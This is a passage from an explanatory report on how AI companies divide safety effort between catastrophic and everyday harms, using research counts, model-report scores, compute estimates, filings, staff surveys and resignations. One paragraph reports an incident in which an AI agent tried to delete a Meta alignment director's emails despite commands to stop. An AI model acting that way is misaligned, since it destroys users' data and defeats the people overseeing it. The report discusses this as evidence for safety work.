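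Expected harm alone doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. According to Saeri and colleagues, organizations following ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, should allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. At a 4.7% chance of catastrophe, that rule would put about 90% of the budget in the example toward preventing catastrophe and 10% toward preventing scams.

That split could be wrong. Suppose the first $10 million spent on scams would prevent a fifth of them, saving $100 million, while the first $10 million spent on the catastrophe would cut its probability by a fiftieth. If that probability starts at 4.7%, the cut prevents $94 million of expected harm. The first $10 million is then slightly better spent on scams, although the catastrophe's expected harm is more than nine times as large.

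The next $10 million may achieve less, because companies tend to use the easiest fixes first. If it would prevent only another $40 million in scam losses, the company should spend it on preventing the catastrophe instead.

How much a developer should spend on reducing a risk also depends on what others can do about it. Banks can block suspicious payments and police can arrest scammers, but only the developer can secure its own networks. A developer might therefore sensibly spend more on securing its model weights than the share of total expected harm from weight theft would suggest. The surveyed experts gave developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other rule-makers, the most responsibility for addressing AI risks, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable.

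### Observed harms or catastrophe first

Those who give priority to observed harms can point to real victims. Atherton told Booth that it is important not to let present harms become "part of the background noise". Companies can also find out whether their efforts to reduce these harms are working. OpenAI could count undesirable responses before and after an update, whereas a team that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.49% may never know that it succeeded. A large enough imagined disaster could also justify any budget, since anyone free to choose its probability can pick one that supports the conclusion they want.

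People who prioritize catastrophic risks reply that waiting for good data could be fatal. A company can use what it learns from early scams to protect later customers, but the deaths of millions in a disaster can't be reversed. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to the risks from much more capable systems. A probability can be uncertain without being low, so ignoring a risk because nobody can measure it amounts to treating it as zero.

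Much of this disagreement is about how far to trust probabilities that nobody can check, and whether spending now would lower them. Some safety work doesn't require choosing between the two kinds of harm because it addresses both. The AI Incident Database includes a report that an AI agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. Such an incident does little direct damage, but it is evidence about whether more powerful agents would obey, and fixing the flaw would help with both kinds of harm.

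An accusation of misallocation is more convincing when it doesn't depend on one disputed number. In the example, a company with $20 million would be making a mistake at all three probabilities if it spent nothing on scams, but only at the highest if it spent nothing on the catastrophe. That result also depends on the assumed effects of the spending. If $10 million could halve the chance of catastrophe, spending nothing to prevent one would be a mistake even at 0.5%.

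## Where AI companies' published research, testing and staff go

Outsiders need to know roughly what a company spends on each danger to show that it spends too much on one and too little on another. Companies seldom publish those amounts, so researchers have instead counted published papers and checked which tests companies report when they release a model.

### Papers on safety and reliability

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers cut the collection roughly in half by searching for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment". They then used a language model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts. It classified 1,178 papers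 as safety and reliability research and sorted them into eight categories.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided credit by author. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper. Counted this way, 16% of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies wrote mainly about testing models before release and about alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

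A separate keyword search found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with topics where AI products can do harm once people are using them.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 | 55% |
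| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 18% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 85% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 94% |

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just of their safety research. Many of the papers the search found aren't safety research, including four-fifths of those on finance, some of which may simply describe how to use a language model in a bank. The totals are also uncertain. Strauss and colleagues give lower ones elsewhere, which would raise the shares to about 5% for companies and 7% for universities.

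Universities are ahead mainly because of medicine and misinformation. On the other topics in the table, companies published about 35 papers per 1,000 and universities about 32. Universities often have medical schools and hospitals, which may explain much of the gap in medicine. Relative to their output, companies published twice as much on accuracy as universities did. Customers notice when a model invents facts or writes faulty code, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who aren't paying for the product. The counts are small, but they fit the explanation that companies follow their commercial interest better than the explanation that they neglect product harms in general.

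#### Work that never becomes a paper

Strauss and colleagues searched by keyword, which can miss research that uses other terms. Their list for behavioural harms includes "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), but not "suicide" or "emotional dependence". They also excluded system cards, which describe a new model and its tests.

Unpublished work on product safety is a much larger gap. Companies run filters, watch for abuse and ban accounts, but the researchers found only four papers on moderation and filtering. They mention that Anthropic had reported people using Claude for recruitment fraud and political bot networks. Anthropic staff must have investigated those accounts, but such investigations rarely produce research papers.

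Fear of lawsuits could widen the gap. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies withhold detailed records of how people use their products partly because the records could reveal bias or manipulation. A company facing a lawsuit over addictive chatbots might therefore study addiction more but publish less about it. Stronger enforceability would then increase its safety effort while reducing the number of papers counted.

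The count is also old for this field. It ended before OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, and before researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere measured how often Claude risked distorting users' beliefs.

### Technical research and what pays for it

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked only at research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by hand, with a language model as a check. They excluded research on products already in use, so their count can't show whether companies neglect it.

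A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers three leading machine-learning conferences up to 2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 accepted papers and classified 2,328 as AI safety research. The table compares the two counts, though their categories don't match exactly and most of the conference papers come from outside the companies.

| Type of research | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conferences, 2019 to 2026 |
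|---|---|---|
| Training models on human preferences and overseeing them | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety (harmful interactions between AI systems) | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1% | 0.2% |

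Delaney and colleagues asked which lines of research a company has a selfish reason to pursue, because they improve its reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful, which gives companies a selfish reason to pursue it. It belongs to the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count.

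They also identified three research areas with few papers, which companies seem unlikely to gain stronger incentives to pursue: model organisms, multi-agent safety, and designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs. Together these made up 3 of the 80 papers. Commercial usefulness explains that pattern fairly well, although human feedback may also have attracted more work because it was producing results.

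Anthropic has since published more on model organisms, according to a list that a reader posted under Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* Such research shows how a company's own technology could deceive people and does little to improve the product. Publishing it is modest evidence that something besides selfish incentives affects what companies study. Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how a general wish to reduce AI risk would affect which topics a company chose.

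#### What the totals can't show

In the conference count, safety research grew from 1.0% of accepted papers in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. That growth is weak evidence about the companies, because the researchers linked only 150 of the 954 safety papers they could check from 2026 to a known safety organization or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. Over the whole period, Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51.

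Only 3 of the 2,328 papers had biological risk as their main topic, though others may cover it under tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies have promised in their safety frameworks to test for biological dangers, so a count based on conference papers would badly understate that work. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing some safety research could help attackers get around it.

Counts also depend on what is classed as safety research. Strauss and colleagues included ethics and bias, while the conference count put them in a separate category. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines this distinction, comparing safety research with ethics research among 69,290 conference papers. If a company moved staff from bias to deception, its safety work would appear to increase under the definition that excludes bias but stay the same under the one that includes it.

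Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers from their titles alone. The share about safety appeared to rise at OpenAI and fall sharply at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on another website, which Finke's software hadn't searched.

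Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes a paper on half of the safety projects but only a tenth of the others. Safety would make up 36% of its papers (50 of 140) but only 10% of its projects. A company could therefore raise its apparent commitment to safety by keeping more of its other research secret.

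### What companies report testing

Model documentation shows more directly what companies check before a release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and scored each from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A report got 0 for leaving a topic out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to make sense of it.

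Industry reports averaged 0.56. The table gives the scores of five companies on four of the topics, with the average for all seven.

| Company | Bias | Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Environmental costs | Privacy | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
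| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index but did worse here than Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company's rank depends on which harms the judges include. The scores measure how fully a company describes its tests, not how good the tests were.

Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers' evaluations scored 2.64 on average, far higher than developers' own. The comparison is probably unfair to developers. Outside studies were sampled because they evaluated one of the seven topics, so they were unlikely to score 0 on it. A developer's report, however, scored 0 on every topic it left out.

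The average for reporting on environmental costs fell from about 2 in mid-2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had already reported these costs, so lack of a method doesn't explain the fall. The decline for bias is less certain. Its average fell from about 1.5 in 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rebounded to 1.09 in the third. The averages fluctuate because different developers release models each quarter, but Meta's reports on bias did become vaguer from one generation of its models to the next.

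#### Why developers test some things and not others

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in model development, evaluation or governance. One, at a for-profit developer, said social impact tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and "it's something we downplay". Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because the subject had become touchy and they didn't want to look bad.

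Salience can therefore reduce what a company reports. When a topic divides the public, anything a company publishes about it may draw criticism, so the safest choice is to publish nothing. The interviews don't show whether companies also stopped testing.

Sensitive content was the most consistently reported topic. One interviewee explained that businesses see offensive output as a bigger threat to their reputations than bias or unequal performance. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer can spread within hours. Unequal performance might affect far more people, but nobody can see it from a single conversation.

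Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but they suggest that developers don't choose these tests mainly by comparing expected harms. One interviewee, however, said that companies run tests to make decisions based on their risk tolerance.

Reuel and colleagues left out tests for biological dangers, so their results can't show whether such tests replaced work on bias. Comparing how many pages a system card has on each subject wouldn't settle the question either, because a trial in which trained scientists try to plan a dangerous experiment with a model's help may fill only two pages yet cost more than thousands of automated questions about bias. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026 partly for running a broader set of tests, but a broader set doesn't necessarily cost more.

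### Staff and computing power

Figures on safety staff are rough because they depend on job titles. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, estimated that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". But an engineer who builds a filter for dangerous questions may belong to a product team, and a researcher on an alignment team may spend most of the week making a model more helpful.

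Computing power, usually called compute, is easier to measure than money and often scarcer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. The estimate covers one week and relies on staff's best efforts to label their work. Gan doesn't report how the 6% was divided among types of harm, so the estimate can't show whether work on biological weapons got more compute than work on mental health.

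Gan also reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If research had used all of the other 73%, safety research's 6% share of that would have been about 4.4% of the total, or roughly $240 million in that quarter. The real amount was probably lower, because the 73% also covers free users and the company's own use of its models.

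OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. This figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6% because it is a share of a fixed amount of compute. If a company's compute quadruples, 20% of the original amount is only 5% of the new total. A group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which would be a much larger commitment than either.

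The share of compute a company uses for safety can understate its safety effort. Biologists who design tests and guards who protect a data centre use hardly any compute, and Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research doesn't need the largest models. Training a new model uses enormous amounts, so a company with a tenth of its researchers on safety could devote much less than a tenth of its compute to it.

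Securities filings could eventually provide better figures, because false statements in them carry legal penalties. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and said in its filing that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", Gan reports. The company would have to record its compute differently before an auditor could check whether safety received a promised share. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies accepted in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

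According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI, and its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but nothing obliges them to spend a particular amount on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so it may be a poor guide to what the founders believe.

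### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The policy addressed catastrophic dangers more than two years before California required a safety framework. No regulator could have fined Anthropic for having no policy, so fear of punishment doesn't directly explain why it wrote one.

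Actual risk is one possible explanation, because preparations for a catastrophe may need to start early. In Gan's model, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75% if a company gives 5% of its compute to safety throughout an 18-month period of rapid progress. Giving 14.8% throughout reduces the chance to 58%. Starting at 25.8% and later returning to 5% reduces it to 52%, with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. Gan didn't measure these risks, but the argument for starting early also applies if the risk is much lower.

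The founders' beliefs about AI risk could equally explain the timing of these policies. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risk was among the main motives of the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. People with those beliefs would have written such policies whether or not a careful estimate supported them. The beliefs might be correct, but an early policy isn't evidence that the company compared catastrophe with other harms and found it worse.

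Enforceability and salience can't be ruled out either. Companies may have expected regulation and hoped that a voluntary policy would delay it or influence what it required. If so, they partly succeeded, since California's law lets each developer write its own framework. Catastrophic risk was also salient in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and the White House collected voluntary commitments from AI companies.

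#### The critics' case

Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities on both commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic events. Better training is the remedy for dangers in the model itself, and it also improves the product. Reducing dangers that come from how a company sells the product might require less advertising, fewer hours of use or access for outside researchers, all of which cost money. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm as evidence that this second kind of danger is already real.

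De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied the language of 75 safety documents from three AI companies. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. They also cite the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, an argument Hoes and Gilardi tested on the public. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a related concern about military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The companies gave up this limit on present-day use when governments became potential customers.

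The evidence for the critics' two claims differs. Commercial interest explains research on human feedback well, but it is a weaker explanation for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Hardly any customers would pay more for a model because it passed such a test, and failing could delay its release. The tests might still help a company's reputation with governments and recruits.

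The claim that companies working on catastrophic risks neglect product harms is harder to support. Companies report extensively on offensive content, and they publish relatively more than universities do on false statements. The topics they neglect, such as environmental harm and the working conditions of data labellers, seldom embarrass a particular company or lose it customers. This pattern fits Hoffman and Ocasio's finding that an industry notices the problems outsiders blame it for. The pattern doesn't show that work on catastrophe caused the neglect, because a company with no interest in catastrophe would have the same reasons to ignore those topics.

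#### Evidence that would decide between them

Budgets broken down by type of harm and by year would be the most useful evidence, because they would show whether spending on biological tests rose with the legal deadlines, followed public discussion or held steady. Steady spending would suggest that companies were acting on conviction or actual risk.

A company's response to a reassuring result could show whether actual risk or conviction guides its safety work. Suppose repeated, well-designed tests found that its models gave no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and its researchers expected the same of the next generation. A company guided by actual risk would move some of the money to another danger, while one guided by conviction would be more likely to keep the team as it was or look for reasons to distrust the tests.

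A company that gives up sales for a safeguard no law requires probably takes the danger seriously. Gan reports that Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited access to models so that safety measures could keep up. But Anthropic also says that demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply. A delay loses less revenue when the company couldn't have served many more customers anyway, so outsiders would need an estimate of the lost revenue before treating the delay as a sacrifice.

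Researchers could test whether work on catastrophic risks crowds out work on product harms by tracking both teams' staff and compute as the company grows. Shares alone would be misleading, because if total compute quadruples and product safety's share falls from 4% to 2%, the product safety team still has twice as much compute as before. The evidence for crowding out would be stronger if a company moved staff from product safety to catastrophic risks, or rejected a product safety project because a catastrophic risk team needed the compute.

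Researchers could also compare everything a company studied with what it published. Finding a lot of unpublished work on emotional dependence would mean that the 4% figure reflects secrecy, while finding none would support the critics. The assessors who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 might be able to make that comparison if their agreements give them access to internal research.

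## What employees and compliance officers report

Employees may know why their company funded one safety project and rejected another, which a count of published papers can't show. Researchers have questioned data protection officers, AI ethics staff, engineers and product managers, and some employees have spoken publicly after resigning. But an employee may not know why managers made a decision, or may give a more respectable reason than the real one.

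### Data protection officers

A data protection officer checks whether an organization follows the GDPR and advises its managers on how to comply. In 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb published a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals. About 74% thought an inspector who walked into an average company would find relevant violations.

About two-thirds of respondents said a fine on their own company would push its managers towards better compliance, and roughly six in ten said the same of a fine on another company. Respondents also said managers care about reputational damage. These answers support the enforceability explanation. They are also consistent with the low fine rates that noyb took from official statistics, because managers may well respond to fines and still neglect their duties if fines are rare.

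But the respondents were predicting what would influence managers rather than reporting what had influenced them. They also have a professional interest in the answer, since managers who fear fines are more likely to listen to them. noyb has an interest too, since according to PPC Land it has filed around 800 enforcement cases against companies such as Google and Apple. People who answer its surveys probably sympathize with its aims.

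In a follow-up survey in July 2025, noyb asked 510 data protection officers which duties take the most time and where time spent does most to protect people's data. It recruited them through social media and a newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers. The most paperwork often comes from relationships between companies and the suppliers that process data for them (noyb, 2026), so a business customer that demands a signed data agreement can direct effort without a regulator's involvement. PPC Land reports that the European Commission's plans to simplify the GDPR differ sharply from the changes that these professionals said would reduce their work.

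### What gets resources for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Three older studies interviewed people who do this work about what helps and hinders them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 19 organizations in late 2019. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) spoke mostly to current and former ethics workers at technology companies. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked people at 25 companies about privacy in consumer AI products.

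| Study | People interviewed | What helped an issue get resources | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26: six product managers, four engineers, four policy staff, three legal staff and nine others | Bad press, legal compliance | No clear owner, no suitable measure of success |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, four of them machine-learning staff outside ethics work | Support from leaders, presenting the issue as product quality | Launch deadlines, performance targets, reorganizations |
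| Lee and colleagues | 35, mostly researchers, engineers and designers | Regulation, business interest | Competing product goals, rewards for speed |

Rakova and colleagues found that most organizations acted only under outside pressure, and that the most common trigger was "catastrophic media attention". Staff also used the threat of coverage before any story existed, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. Studies that count published articles miss this effect, because problems fixed to avoid a scandal never appear in the news.

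Nineteen of the 35 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said that regulation drove their privacy work. Nine mentioned business interests, and five mentioned a personal wish to build socially responsible AI. One engineer said of the work that "we don't do it by choice". Social responsibility would probably have come up more often if interviewees were just giving respectable reasons.

The two studies' findings may differ because one covers privacy and the other algorithmic fairness. The GDPR already carried large fines for privacy breaches, whereas few laws in 2019 dealt specifically with unfair algorithms. Staff may cite regulators where regulators have power and journalists elsewhere. The samples also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

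Six of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that compliance requirements also discouraged them from going further. When one lead designer raised privacy concerns, colleagues resisted because the product was already compliant. A law can therefore raise effort at companies that were doing very little while giving others a reason to stop at the minimum. This danger is greatest where a company sets its own minimum, as with AI safety frameworks.

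#### Launches, targets and owners

Many of the obstacles came from ordinary business pressures. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that product teams were friendly but short of time before a launch. Some of the workers avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. This works for flaws that customers notice but is less useful for harms to people who aren't customers.

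Performance targets made the problem worse. An intern at a large technology company had to show that a safeguard that reduced user engagement would save more money than it cost. He never saw anyone prove this. Companies measure engagement every day, but the harm a safeguard prevents may leave no trace, so a manager who demands equally precise evidence for both will nearly always favour engagement. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem.

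Unclear ownership was another obstacle, as the attention-based view would predict. One interviewee in Rakova and colleagues' study said coworkers asked "Whose job is this?" when someone raised algorithmic fairness. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release.

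Interviewees who want more ethics work may blame managers for rejecting ideas that weren't very good. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director outside the ethics field who said his company was well managed and that he had never needed its fairness team, though academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racially biased algorithms. His account isn't obviously more reliable than the ethics workers', and only internal records could show which projects deserved funding.

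Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People at the most secretive companies were probably the least likely to talk.

### More recent studies of AI staff

The older studies describe a field that was still forming. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that staff had become more aware of responsible AI and that companies had made the work more professional and routine, so the volunteers of 2019 may be less typical now. Training and organizational support remained uneven, and staff in the older studies also complained of weak support.

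Little of the research in the review can establish causes. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the findings may not apply to Chinese developers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, so they know the field but also have a stake in its reputation.

Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the expectation of regulation to encourage companies to build up responsible-AI staff before a law applies. German firms mostly waited until the GDPR took effect to rewrite their privacy policies, but companies may start hiring and training earlier because these take longer than editing a document.

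#### Support from leaders

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) studied product managers who work with generative AI. After adjusting for firm size and industry, it found that the odds of each responsible practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high when leaders were committed. Where there were written principles, the odds were 1.83 times as high for data privacy and 7.06 times as high for responsible-AI training. Results for incentives were mixed.

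Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures are larger than the corresponding ratios of percentages. If 20% of managers without such support followed a practice, odds 4.42 times as high would mean that about 52% of managers with it did, which is 2.6 times the percentage.

The results support the claim in Ali and colleagues' interviews that leaders matter, but they don't show what motivates them. A chief executive might back safety work out of fear of a fine, after reading about a scandal, or because of a careful risk estimate. Companies that already do a lot of safety work may also be more likely to write principles.

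#### How developers rank risks

For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024 and asked them to rank five privacy risks by how urgently they need addressing. Lower numbers mean more urgent, and random ranking would give each risk an average of 3.

| Risk | Ranked most urgent | Ranked least urgent | Average rank |
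|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as deepfakes | 7 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Poor management of data | 7 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Models memorizing and leaking data | 7 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended later use of prompts and user data | 3 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Attacks that extract private data from a model | 1 | 4 | 3.28 |

The averages are close together because the developers disagreed. If specialists can't agree on which of five privacy risks is most urgent, a company can defend almost any split of its privacy budget as a response to actual risk.

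The developers' reasons for their rankings were also mixed. Some ranked extraction attacks low because they require skill and are therefore less likely, which is how someone estimating expected harm would reason. A few developers who ranked a risk highly also recalled a recent incident. Salience could explain those rankings, but people who already consider a risk serious may remember more examples of it.

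Several developers ranked a risk lower because solutions already existed. That makes sense if the company has put the solution in place, but otherwise an available fix is a reason to act sooner. Klymenko and colleagues found that developers knew about many safeguards but, apart from a few such as anonymization, reported little use of them. One developer said companies could control data leakage if they weren't "in a hurry to push out models".

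### Risks named in annual reports

US law requires listed companies to publish annual reports with a section on the most significant risks to the company or its shares. False or incomplete statements in these reports can lead to fines and lawsuits. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of the reports for mentions of AI.

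The share of companies that named AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Over the same period, the share that mentioned AI in the description of their business rose only from 12% to nearly 25%. For 2024, 26% of all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business. Some of them may face real danger from other people's use of AI, such as fraud. Others may have added a standard warning because leaving it out could bring a lawsuit and including it takes almost no effort.

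The researchers read 444 statements from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology firms, to see which risks they named. Companies most often named legal and competitive risks. Mentions of cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures were growing, but many statements were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

This ranking is a poor guide to actual risk to the public, because the law requires companies to report dangers to themselves and their investors. If a product did $500 million of harm to strangers but cost its maker only $5 million in settlements, a maker with billions in profit might not consider that worth reporting. It would put a copyright suit that threatened its main product near the top of the list.

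The timing doesn't separate enforceability from salience either. Most of the rise came after ChatGPT made AI famous in 2022, when US regulators were also warning companies about misleading AI claims. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier research on climate and cybersecurity, which found that companies often played down those risks until regulators intervened. This suggests that enforcement affects what companies disclose, but it doesn't show whether they also spend more on reducing the risk.

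The sample also represents frontier AI developers poorly. Most listed companies use AI that others built, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed in those years. The interview studies have a similar limit, since many participants worked on products such as recommendation systems or customer-service chatbots. A bank that buys a chatbot has little reason to employ specialists in biological weapons, so its priorities are weak evidence of how a frontier developer divides effort between catastrophic and everyday harms.

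### Employees who left in 2026

Departing staff at frontier developers provide more direct evidence, but it comes from very few people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both cared more about beating competitors than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

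According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. If he is right, better risk estimates would change little, because the people involved already think the danger is serious. A rule that bound every developer could help, since obeying it wouldn't put one company behind the others.

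Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune republished. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

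Hubinger's reply is useful because it comes from someone who stayed at the company and had reason to present its work favourably. It also shows that people who agree about a risk can disagree about whether their employer is responding responsibly. Admitting that the company has no plan would be an unlikely way to advertise, though sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

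David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) says he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), and argued in an essay in The Atlantic that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Ethics workers at other technology companies had told Ali and colleagues much the same several years earlier.

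Robinson more specifically criticized OpenAI for releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, an approach he said "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his warning that those failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

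If Robinson is right, OpenAI's safety effort responds to failures that have already happened. That pattern, like the company's response to the Hugging Face hack, is consistent with allocating effort either by salience or by actual risk. The approach works badly for catastrophic risks, because the first failure may itself be the catastrophe.

People who leave a company are not typical of its employees. Those who think it handles safety well have less reason to resign over it, and hardly anyone would report their departure if they left for another job. Those who stay may keep quiet to protect their careers. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between these dismissals and Robinson's departure, but such dismissals could make other staff more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

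Coxon and Robinson also saw different parts of the work. A pretraining researcher sees how a company builds its models, and the lead writer of launch reports sees what it checks before a release. Neither necessarily sees the full budget. In public, Coxon and Robinson have mainly discussed whether companies do enough about safety overall, and have said much less about whether weapons tests, child protection or network security gets too large a share of the effort.

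An anonymous survey of all staff at a frontier developer would reduce the bias towards accounts from former employees. The most informative questions would be about particular decisions, such as which safety project managers last rejected and what reason they gave at the time. Researchers could compare the answers with meeting notes and budgets to help identify reasons that people had improved in hindsight.

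## What AI companies changed after scandals, lawsuits and incidents

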